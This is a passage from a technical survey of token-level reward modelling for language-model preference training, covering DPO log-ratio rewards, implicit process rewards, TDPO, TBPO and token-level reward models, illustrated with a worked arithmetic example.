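A network can also fit preference labels by scoring little more than the opening of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the responses in four preference datasets to the first half or less and kept the original labels. They then used the Bradley–Terry loss to train reward models on the shortened responses, starting from a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They measured how often each model scored the better response higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

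| Training data | Test questions | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | All | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| Skywork | Reasoning | 70.4% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| UltraFeedback | All | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reasoning | 70.6% | 69.0% | 66.8% | 56.5% |
| RLHFlow | All | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| RLHFlow | Reasoning | 59.8% | 83.7% | 78.9% | 57.2% |
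| SHP | All | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |
| SHP | Reasoning | 56.2% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 54.5% |

Training on the first half of each response matched or beat training on full responses for three datasets and came within a point for UltraFeedback. With the first 40%, the UltraFeedback score was 2 points lower than with full responses. Training on the first quarter lowered scores by 3 to 10 points. Qi and colleagues included SHP, where people wrote the responses and supplied the preferences, because language models wrote the responses in the other three datasets. The similar result on SHP suggests that the pattern doesn't come only from the way language models write.

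The averages combine large gains and large losses. For Skywork, keeping 40% of each response lowered accuracy on ordinary chat questions from 80.7% to 70.4% but raised accuracy on reasoning questions by more than 10 points. For RLHFlow, half-length responses raised reasoning accuracy by 24 points, which accounts for the overall gain. Qi and colleagues suggest that cutting the responses removes noise, but they give only one result for each setting. Some of these differences look like variation between training runs, since the Skywork reasoning score fell to 70.6% at one third of the response and then recovered to 74.5% at one quarter.

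Training a language model directly gave the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B, tuned with DPO on full Skywork responses, won 24.9% of comparisons against a baseline model, with GPT-4o as the judge and a correction for length. Tuning on the first half of each response gave 25.2%, and on the first 40% gave 24.9%. Tuning on the first quarter gave 21.1%, slightly below the untuned model's 21.5%.

Qi and colleagues also compared an existing DPO-trained model with its reference model, token by token. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of a response and became more alike as it went on. In another test, the DPO-trained model wrote only the opening and the reference model finished the response. For the same amount of drift from the reference model, these responses scored higher on a separate reward model than responses produced by blending the two models' probabilities throughout.

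These findings are worrying for late reasoning steps. If a reward model can predict most labels from the opening, training on them does little to teach it to check what comes later. By the shaping argument, it could give nearly all the reward to early tokens and still fit the data, so a mistake at token 9,000 might barely affect the score. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve test results while moving the model further from what people value.

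The experiments don't show that the opening caused the judges' preferences. A better writer tends to produce better openings and better endings, so the first half can predict the label even if the judge based the decision on the last line. They also don't show that the second half contains no useful information, because a reward model with 2 billion parameters may be unable to check the reasoning there. The decline in drift is ambiguous too, since a model that has started a certain kind of answer will usually continue it without further adjustment.

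The experiments also used ordinary responses rather than chains of thought with thousands of tokens, and two chains can be identical until near the end. Cutting the two shirt solutions before the tax figure leaves two identical texts, one of them labeled better, so no reward model could learn anything from that pair.

### If people judge decisions instead of rewards

All of these inferences assume that people compare summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall regret. Where each action has a certain result, as in writing text, the regret of a segment $A$ is

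$$\text{regret}(A) = -\sum_t A^{*}(s_t,a_t) = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^{*}$ is the future reward that the best policy would collect and $A^{*}$ is the advantage under that policy. The chance of preferring $A$ to $B$ is then $\sigma(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))$.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between summed reward and regret with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The second clip has the lower summed reward because of the scrape, but most people would probably prefer it. In a grid-world game, they found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and that rewards learned under the regret model produced better policies.

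That evidence comes from clips of a game, and the regret model requires judges to recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic when judges lack expertise. Judges of a long mathematical argument are likely to lack that expertise.

The two models make identical predictions for complete responses to the same prompt. The responses share a starting point and neither has any future reward after it ends, so the difference in their regret is the difference in their total reward. Ordinary preference labels therefore can't show which model describes the judges, however many are collected. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either model.

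The summed-reward and regret models make different predictions for unfinished work. Suppose a judge compares two unfinished proofs, one close to a solution and the other at a dead end with few tokens left. If all the reward comes at the end, both have a summed reward of zero so far, so the summed-reward model predicts that the judge is equally likely to prefer either. The regret model also includes what each proof could still achieve, so it predicts that the judge is more likely to prefer the first.

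Even when the reward and advantage models make the same predictions, their fitted token scores mean different things. If the scores are rewards, finding the best policy requires planning ahead, because a low-reward token may lead to higher rewards later. If they are optimal advantages, they already include later consequences, so the best policy picks the highest-scoring token at each step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when people's choices follow regret but training treats the fitted scores as rewards. For text, this mistake doesn't change the best policy, because the optimal advantage is the original reward after shaping with $F = V^{*}$. It can still affect step checking, clipped updates and short-horizon search.

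In the shirt example, the best possible solver would notice the mistake after writing 4 and still answer 33. If judges care only about the final answer, the 4 therefore has zero regret, and the entire 2-point loss falls on the token that ends the response with 34 uncorrected. If judges score a repaired chain 0.2 lower than a clean one, the 4 has a regret of 0.2 and the ending token has the other 1.8. The 4 accounts for most of the loss only if the continuation policy often fails to correct it or loses a lot of reward when it does.

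## Reading token rewards from a model's own probabilities

Preference labels leave open how a response's score divides among its tokens. DPO settles the matter by comparing two sets of probabilities. A token that training made more likely gets a positive score, and a token that training made less likely gets a negative one. This score is the log-ratio reward,

$$\hat r(s,a) = b\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

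where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the trained model's probability of writing token $a$ after prefix $s$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ is the reference model's, and $b$ is a positive constant that most papers write as $\beta$. Suppose the reference model writes 3 for the tax on the shirt 80% of the time and 4 the rest of the time, and training raises the 80% to 90%. With $b = 0.1$, the 3 scores +0.012 and the 4 scores −0.069.

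These numbers need no second reward network and no labels on steps. Whether they measure how much a token helped is a harder question.

### From the training objective to a score for each token

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the log-ratio reward from the usual RLHF objective of reward minus a drift penalty, written out token by token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(r(s_t,a_t) - b\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

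Let $V^{*}(s)$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect after prefix $s$, now with the penalties subtracted. It is zero for a finished response. Appending token $a$ to $s$ gives the prefix $s'$, so the token is worth $r(s,a) + V^{*}(s')$ before its own penalty is subtracted.

The next step is to find the best probabilities at a single prefix. They are the reference probabilities, reweighted by the exponential of what each token is worth:

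$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V^{*}(s'))/b}}{Z(s)}, \qquad V^{*}(s) = b\log Z(s),$$

where $Z(s)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any other choice $\pi$ at this prefix collects less, by $b$ times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi^{*}$. The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the first, and it is zero only when the two are the same.

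Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score of each token:

$$b\,\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^{*}(s') - V^{*}(s).$$

The log-ratio is therefore the original reward plus the change in optimal value, which is potential-based shaping with $F = V^{*}$. If the only reward comes at the end, each earlier token's score is the change in $V^{*}$ that it causes.

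Adding the scores along a response cancels all the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^{*}(\text{prompt})$. Two responses to the same prompt share that last term, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the DPO loss for a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^l_t,a^l_t)\Big).$$

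Unlimited preference labels determine the log-ratios once $b$ and the reference model are fixed, but they cannot determine the token rewards. Suppose two trained models predict the same preference between every two complete responses to a prompt. Their total log-ratios then differ by the same constant for every response, so the first model's probability for each response is a fixed multiple of the second's. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so the multiple must be 1 and the models are identical. The choice of $b$ and the reference model supplies the information that the preferences lack, so changing either would turn the same preferences into different token scores.

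### How far to trust a log-ratio

The derivation describes the optimal policy for the reward behind the preferences, which a real DPO run only approximates. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. So one can always read a token's log-ratio as a reward plus a change in value, even after training on random labels, but that reward may have little to do with what the judges wanted.

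A score of zero is not neutral either. Under the reference model's own probabilities, the average score is $-b$ times a KL divergence, which is negative whenever the models differ. In the example with $b = 0.1$, the weighted average of +0.012 and −0.069 is about −0.004. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. The negative average helps explain why the scores of those responses then fall during DPO, although the scores of rejected responses fall further. A checker that flags every token below zero would therefore flag a good deal of sound text.

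The evidence that DPO finds the responsible token is an illustrative example. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changing the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. Because the second error also stood out, the model was probably not just giving lower rewards to everything after the first.

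Both errors contradict the post, so a model could find them by comparing the summary with its source. Finding a wrong step in a derivation instead requires following the reasoning. Rafailov and colleagues call the result an early qualitative sign and ask for a large-scale study.

They also tested the scores in a search. Under the derivation, the continuation with the most reward is the one to which the DPO model assigns the highest probability. Keeping five candidate texts at a time instead of one raised the model's win rate, the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-preferred ones, by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the scores.

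### What the sum over a prefix means

A single log-ratio is hard to interpret without knowing $V^{*}$. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, give the running total a meaning that doesn't depend on how the model learned. Let $q(s)$ be the sum of the log-ratios of all tokens written so far, and let $r(y)$ be the same sum over a complete response $y$. Then

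$$q(s) = b\,\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(y)/b}\big].$$

In words, the score of a prefix is an exponential average of the final scores that would result if the reference model wrote the rest. The reference model is thus the continuation policy. The proof takes three lines. Write $y$ as the prefix $s$ followed by the remaining tokens $z$:

$$e^{r(y)/b} = \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}$$

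$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}\Big] = \sum_z \pi(z\mid s) = 1$$

$$b\,\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/b}\big] = b\,\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} = q(s).$$

Here $\pi(s)$ means the probability of the response tokens in $s$, given the prompt. The whole argument is in the middle line, and it requires only that probabilities sum to 1 and that the reference model can produce anything the trained model can.

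The proof assumes nothing about preferences, correct answers or training, so the identity holds for any two language models and doesn't by itself show that the scores measure preference or correctness. If $\pi$ is a copy of the reference model, every score is zero and the identity holds trivially. If $\pi$ is tuned to write in French, $q(s)$ correctly predicts how French the rest of the response will be.

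The quantity $r(y)$ is the model's own implied score. The identity guarantees that the scores of unfinished chains agree with the implied scores of finished ones, but training has to make those implied scores match real quality for every continuation that matters to the average, including those unlike any labelled response. Yuan and colleagues call their scorer an implicit process reward model and describe it as free, because training on whole responses also yields scores for the steps. Every error in the whole-response scores still carries over to the step scores.

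### How the scaling constant moves the blame

An exponential average gives extra weight to the best outcomes, and $b$ sets how much. Yuan and colleagues prove that $q(s)$ lies between the plain average of the final scores and the highest, approaching the average as $b$ grows and the highest score as $b$ shrinks.

In the shirt example, suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the reference model has the chances of success assumed earlier (0.80 before the tax figure, 0.98 after a 3 and 0.10 after a 4). A prefix with chance $p$ of success then has the value $b\log(1-p+p\,e^{1/b})$.

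| | Plain average | $b = 1$ | $b = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax figure | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| After a 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| After a 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Change caused by the 3 | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Change caused by the 4 | −0.70 | −0.71 | −0.10 |

A model's actual log-ratios start from zero at the prompt, so its values would all be lower than these by the same constant, but the changes would be identical.

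At $b = 0.05$ the wrong tax figure is penalized by only 0.10, because a one-in-ten chance of repair is enough to keep the average near its maximum. The other 0.88 of the penalty falls on later tokens, as the chain runs out of chances to correct itself. Someone looking for the lowest-scoring token would probably pick one near the final answer and miss the 4. The regret model shifted the blame in the same way.

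These figures also depend on the reward's scale. If a right answer scored 0.05 instead of 1 and $b$ stayed at 0.05, the penalty for the 4 would be 0.035, which is 71% of the gap between right and wrong, the same share as at $b = 1$. As the gap grows to many times $b$, the penalty levels off at $b$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the two chances, here $0.05 \times \ln 8 \approx 0.10$. Yuan and colleagues used $b = 0.05$ in their experiments, but to work out how their model would treat a repairable error, one would also need to know how far apart its scores for right and wrong solutions were.

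Yuan and colleagues argue that marking a step as good if any sampled continuation succeeds overrates it, while using the share of successes underrates it when the sampling model is weak. They suggest that a value between these two estimates may be more accurate than either. Their argument makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because a number between two biased estimates can still be further from the truth than one of them. The true value also depends on which model is meant to finish the chain.

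### The best-of-N experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics. They sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They used these outcome labels to train four implicit reward models that differ only in their loss. DPO and NCA learn from pairs of one right and one wrong solution, so the pairs come from answer checks rather than from a judge's preferences. KTO and an ordinary cross-entropy loss learn from single labeled solutions.

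The test was best-of-N selection on 500 problems from MATH. Three models of different strength each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem. Each reward model gave every solution the score of its worst step and selected the highest-scoring one. The table shows accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions, and the last column shows how well each reward model solves the problems on its own.

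| Scorer | Accuracy of chosen solutions | Accuracy as a solver |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no further training | 45.8% | 45.2% |

For comparison, Yuan and colleagues rebuilt Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that learns step labels from sampled continuations, on the same problems and solutions. It reached 47.8%, and all four implicit models except KTO beat it. The best of six publicly available reward models reached 49.1%, though these were trained on other data.

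The methods differ more in computation than in accuracy. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 more completions. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting the data and training Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy model. Scoring solutions offsets some of that saving because it requires running both the trained model and the reference model. The whole process took about 41% longer than with an ordinary reward model when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and 10% longer when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote them.

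The last row of the table shows that Llama's plain probabilities, with no reward training and no reference model, choose solutions about as well as KTO and only 4.6 points worse than the best trained scorer. Yuan and colleagues also removed the reference model from the trained scorers without losing accuracy. They note that the identity still holds in this case, because removing the reference model is equivalent to using one that gives every token the same probability. But such a model continues a chain with random tokens, so the prefix score would be an average over meaningless continuations. Since the scores choose solutions equally well with or without the reference model, good best-of-N results are weak evidence that they measure how well a chain is likely to turn out.

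Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. When the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, accuracy under the cross-entropy scorer fell from 70.6% with 4 samples to 67.2% with 64. A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but also more incorrect ones that happen to score well.

The DPO-trained model was the best scorer but the worst solver, with its accuracy in the solver column falling from 45.2% to 25.8%. One likely reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between right and wrong solutions. The model can widen that gap by making both less likely, which shifts probability to text outside the training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had pointed out this risk. A model trained this way can still be useful for judging another model's reasoning, even if it reasons poorly itself.

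Yuan and colleagues also trained the DPO scorer further on the step labels from their Math-Shepherd data, raising the scores of good steps and lowering those of bad ones. Average accuracy barely changed, going from 50.4% to 50.1% when calculated from the nine individual results. The averages they print, 49.3% and 49.2%, don't match those results but show the same lack of effect. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless. Their labels came from sampled continuations, which are noisy, and another training method might have made better use of them. The result also doesn't conflict with the gains Lightman and colleagues reported from human step labels, because no human labelled the steps here.

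Best-of-N measures whether a scorer picks a good solution from N candidates. A scorer could do this well by relying on the final answer or the general style, without identifying where a bad solution went wrong. Several reward models look weaker on tests that require them to find the wrong step. Those tests are best discussed with the methods that estimate success from each point in the chain.

### Same labels, different scorer

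The token scores can be no better than the response scores they add up to, so it matters how well log-ratios rank whole responses. The natural comparison is an explicit reward model, which starts from the same language model and is trained on the same pairs with the same loss. It computes the score by applying a single linear layer to the network's internal representation of the finished response. The original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues left open which of the two would work better on unfamiliar data, although its first results suggested little difference.

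Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the explicit model generalizes better to new datasets. They trained both types on human or AI preferences from one of three chat datasets, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested each on five other datasets. On held-out data from the training set, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%. The margin was modest, with the implicit model losing 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most.

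A margin of that size can still matter when training uses the scores repeatedly. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label new responses. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's. They did not test reasoning or code.

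*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit model can learn to recognise valid answers without learning to write them. This counts against a popular explanation for its weakness, that it has a harder job because it must learn to write good responses in order to recognise them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and which are easy to check but hard to find. After training, the implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it could not produce any valid routes. This is possible because the log-ratio measures how much more likely a route has become relative to the reference model, not how likely it is. If the reference model writes a valid route once in a billion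 attempts, training can make every valid route 150 times more likely and the model will still almost never write one.

Their own explanation is that log-ratios are tied to particular words. Suppose training on a pair raises the score of the preferred response. In an explicit model whose representations stay fixed, the score of some new response changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{w} - h_{l}\big\rangle,$$

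where $h$ stands for the internal representation of a response and the brackets measure how far two representations point the same way. Representations capture a good deal of meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response goes up as well. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the two responses share. The probabilities at any position sum to 1, so making "yes" more likely leaves less for "certainly". Training can thereby lower the score of a response that means the same as the one it just rewarded.

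The effect was strong in a small experiment by Razin and colleagues, who trained both types of model to prefer four hand-written expressions of agreement to four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned to prefer the paraphrases of disagreement.

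A training set of eight fixed responses is an extreme case. The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two ordinary preference datasets, one of general chat and one of mathematics.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
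| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics, worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an exception. After training on chat, implicit models judged mathematics and code better than explicit models did, by 10 points. Razin and colleagues do not explain this result, and they leave open whether implicit models consistently do better in some settings. The evidence therefore shows that log-ratios generalise worse to new wording for familiar content, but not that they generalise worse everywhere.

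For long reasoning, that weakness seems the more important one, because models make the same few kinds of mistake in many different phrasings, and a policy in training keeps changing how it writes. A scorer that learned to mark down "the tax is 4" should also mark down "adding four dollars of tax". The fifth row is a reason for concern, because the implicit models were almost perfect on mathematics that resembled their training data and barely better than chance on mathematics that did not. The scorers in the best-of-N experiments had an easier task, since one of the three models whose solutions they judged had also written their training data. However, both comparisons of implicit with explicit models scored only complete responses, so they did not measure how the weakness affects the scores of individual steps.

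### Changing the objective to work token by token

DPO's loss constrains only the total rewards of the two responses. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a separate goal for each token. At every prefix, the model should choose tokens with a high advantage under the reference model, less a penalty for drifting from that model at that prefix. This differs slightly from DPO, because DPO's log-ratio measures progress on the assumption that the best policy will write the rest of the response, while this goal assumes that the reference model will.

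Solving it gives a different rule for reading off a token's worth:

$$A^{\text{ref}}(s,a) = b\,\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + b\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The second term is the same for every token that could follow the prefix. With it included, the log-ratio averages zero under the reference model, so zero is neutral again. In the shirt example, a model at this optimum would give +0.18 for the 3 and −0.70 for the 4 for any value of $b$, because the rule recovers the plain-average advantage.

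Putting these advantages into the Bradley–Terry formula produces the DPO loss with one addition. Write $u$ for DPO's difference in total log-ratio and $D(y)$ for the sum of the KL terms at all the prefixes of response $y$. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(u - b\,[D(l) - D(w)]\big).$$

The addition counteracts a tendency Zeng and colleagues observed in DPO for the model to drift from the reference much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. They call this version TDPO1. A second version, TDPO2, halves the new term and treats $D(w)$ within it as a fixed number when computing each update, so the term no longer pushes the model to drift further on preferred responses.

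They measured accuracy and diversity on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with Pythia 2.8B. Diversity here is the entropy of 25 sampled responses, which is higher when the responses vary more.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO1 | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO2 | 67.3% | 4.92 |

The derived version accounts for less than one point of the gain in accuracy. Most of the gain comes from the adjustments in TDPO2, which Zeng and colleagues made to keep training stable. The increase in diversity, by contrast, appears with the derived version. In other tests, TDPO earned more reward than DPO for the same drift when writing positive film reviews, and TDPO2 won more of GPT-4's comparisons on about 80 open-ended questions in subjects such as writing, mathematics and the humanities. None of these tests measures whether the advantages are assigned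 to the right tokens.

*TokenRatio* replaces the comparison of totals with a comparison at every position. Its method, TBPO, applies the preference label to the two responses' next tokens, each after its own prefix. By that standard, TDPO still works at the level of whole responses, because it only redistributes one comparison among the tokens.

Once the two responses have diverged, one prefix may already be much better than the other, and the next token should not get credit for that. TBPO therefore includes a weight that depends on the two prefixes but not on the tokens being compared. In one variant, TBPO-Q, a token's score is the expected final reward if the reference model continues after it, and a small added network estimates the weight. In the other, TBPO-A, the score is the token's advantage, and the weight comes from KL terms like those in TDPO.

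If the weight were always 1 and the loss logistic, training would apply DPO's loss separately at each position and sum the results. This is a much stricter requirement than DPO's, under which one decisive token can account for the whole preference while the others keep a score of zero. A loss at each position pushes the score of every token in the preferred response above that of its counterpart, including tokens that had no influence on the outcome.

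The assumption holds up in the shirt example. If right answers score 1.5 and wrong ones −0.5, judges prefer a right answer to a wrong one 88% of the time. Right after the tax figure, TBPO-Q would predict that the chain with the 3 wins 85% of the time. This is close to the actual rate of about 84% that the chain would have if the reference model finished both chains and judges compared the results. At the last token, TBPO-Q predicts the correct 88%.

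TBPO-A does worse at the end of the chains. Once they contain a 3 and a 4, little remains to be decided, so even if all the remaining advantage fell on the final token, the difference would be only 0.24 and the predicted preference 56%. The labels at that position still favour the correct chain 88% of the time, because they are copied from the label for the whole response. Training would tend to inflate the credit of late tokens to close the gap between 56% and 88%. The longer a chain runs after its decisive step, the more positions have a label unrelated to their tokens.

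*TokenRatio* reports better alignment, steadier training and more varied output than earlier methods on instruction following, helpful and harmless dialogue, and summarisation. Its assumption would face a much harder test on long mathematical chains, where a decisive step may come thousands of tokens before the end.

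## Separate models that score each token

When a language model's own probabilities serve as the rewards, raising the score of one token lowers the scores of its alternatives, including those that mean the same thing. A separate scorer avoids this by outputting a number for each token in context without generating text. Preference labels still compare only complete responses, so the designer has to choose how to combine the token scores into a response score, and that choice affects which tokens get credit.

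### From token scores to a ranking

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained a network to give every token a score between 0 and 1. They combined the token scores of each response into one number, $u$, and fitted these numbers to a ranking of $K$ responses to the same prompt. The fit uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

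$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{u_i}}.$$

With two responses and $u$ equal to the sum of the token scores, this is the token version of the Bradley–Terry model.

A plain sum favours length because every score is positive. If each token in a 200-token response scores 0.5, the total is 100, which beats a 100-token response whose tokens all score 0.9. When judges prefer the shorter response, training has to push down the scores in the longer one, even for tokens that did no harm. Yang and colleagues therefore tried an average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum:

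$$u_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\bar T}{T}\sum_t r_t, \qquad u_{\text{max}} = \bar T\,\tau \log \sum_t e^{r_t/\tau}, \qquad u_{\text{min}} = -\bar T\,\tau \log \sum_t e^{-r_t/\tau},$$

where $T$ is the response's length, $\bar T$ is the average length of the responses in the ranking, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the last two formulas single out the extreme token.

With an average, many slightly high scores can offset one very low score, so the label provides little information about where the low score should go. A sharp minimum is more restrictive because it requires the rejected chain to contain a token that scores lower than any in the preferred chain. The two shirt solutions share an opening, so that token must be the 4 or a later one. A sharp maximum instead requires the preferred chain to contain a token that scores higher than any in the rejected chain, which puts the credit on the 3 or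 a later token. Neither rule determines whether the decisive token is the tax figure or the final answer.

The experiments used $\tau = 2$, which makes the soft maximum and minimum far from sharp. With scores between 0 and 1, the most influential token has at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as much influence on $u$ as the least influential one. The formulas also bring back a length effect. If every token has score $r$, the soft maximum is $\bar T(r + 2\log T)$ and the soft minimum is $\bar T(r - 2\log T)$. A response more than 1.65 times as long as its rival therefore always wins under the soft maximum and loses under the soft minimum, regardless of its token scores. Yang and colleagues describe the soft minimum as unaffected by length, which is true of a sharp minimum but not of this formula.

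The results fit this analysis. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to summarise news articles and measured word overlap with reference summaries. On one dataset the average scored 40.9, the soft minimum 40.8, the sum 40.7 and the soft maximum 40.0, and the order was the same on the other dataset. They suggest that the soft maximum did worst because a few key words can't make a good summary, but its preference for long summaries could also explain the result. When the task was to write five-token prompts for a text classifier, length could not affect the result, and the soft maximum came first on two of three datasets, though by no more than half a point.

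The token scores seem to have mattered more than the formula. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with a single learned score per response, most of the advantage over earlier methods disappeared. The rankings came from automatic metrics, not people. In a note added in January 2025, they report follow-up work with an 8-billion-parameter model, in which token-level rewards raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, from 36.6% to 49.3%. That work also proposes rewarding meaningful segments of text because single tokens are too fine a unit.

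### How Q-RM turns preferences into token scores

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, also average token scores, but derive a meaning for them. Their Q-function reward model, Q-RM, outputs an unrestricted number $Z(s,a)$, called a logit, for each token after each prefix. A softmax turns the logits at a prefix into probabilities:

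$$\phi(s,a) = \frac{e^{Z(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Z(s,a')}}.$$

Chen and colleagues call $\phi$ a discriminative policy. It has the form of a language model's next-token distribution, but it scores text that another model has written.

The derivation starts from an objective that adds a bonus for entropy, meaning the unpredictability of the policy's choices, to the total reward. This replaces the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Solving for the best policy at each prefix gives

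$$b\log\phi^{*}(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - V^{*}(s),$$

where $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the best total that a policy can collect after writing $a$, and $V^{*}(s)$ is the best total from the prefix. Both include the entropy bonus. The equation resembles the one behind the log-ratio reward, but without a reference model.

The next step puts the average reward of each response into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred response $w$ of $N$ tokens and a rejected response $l$ of $M$ tokens, the intermediate values cancel and leave

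$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma\Big(\frac{b}{N}\sum_t \log\phi^{*}(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \frac{b}{M}\sum_t \log\phi^{*}(s^l_t,a^l_t) - \delta\Big), \qquad \delta = \Big(\frac{1}{M}-\frac{1}{N}\Big)V^{*}(\text{prompt}).$$

The term $\delta$ remains because averaging divides the prompt's value by two different lengths. Computing each $\log\phi^{*}$ exactly would require a logit for every word in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues rewrite it using $z$, the largest logit at the prefix:

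$$\log\phi^{*}(s,a) = \big(Z(s,a) - z\big) - \log\sum_{a'} e^{Z(s,a') - z}.$$

They then make two approximations. The sum over the vocabulary contributes between zero and the policy's entropy, so they drop it on the assumption that the best policy is almost deterministic. They also combine $\delta$ and the difference in average largest logits into a single number, $\gamma$, and use the same value for every pair. The training loss is then

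$$-\log\sigma\Big(b\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_t Z(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_t Z(s^l_t,a^l_t)\Big] - \gamma\Big), \qquad b = 0.2,\; \gamma = 2.$$

The entropy approximation introduces little error if the assumption holds. Chen and colleagues measured an average entropy of about 0.078 in a 70-billion-parameter chat model. Multiplied by 0.2, this would shift the number inside $\sigma$ by at most about 0.016. But they measured this before Q-RM training, and the final loss doesn't keep the entropy low.

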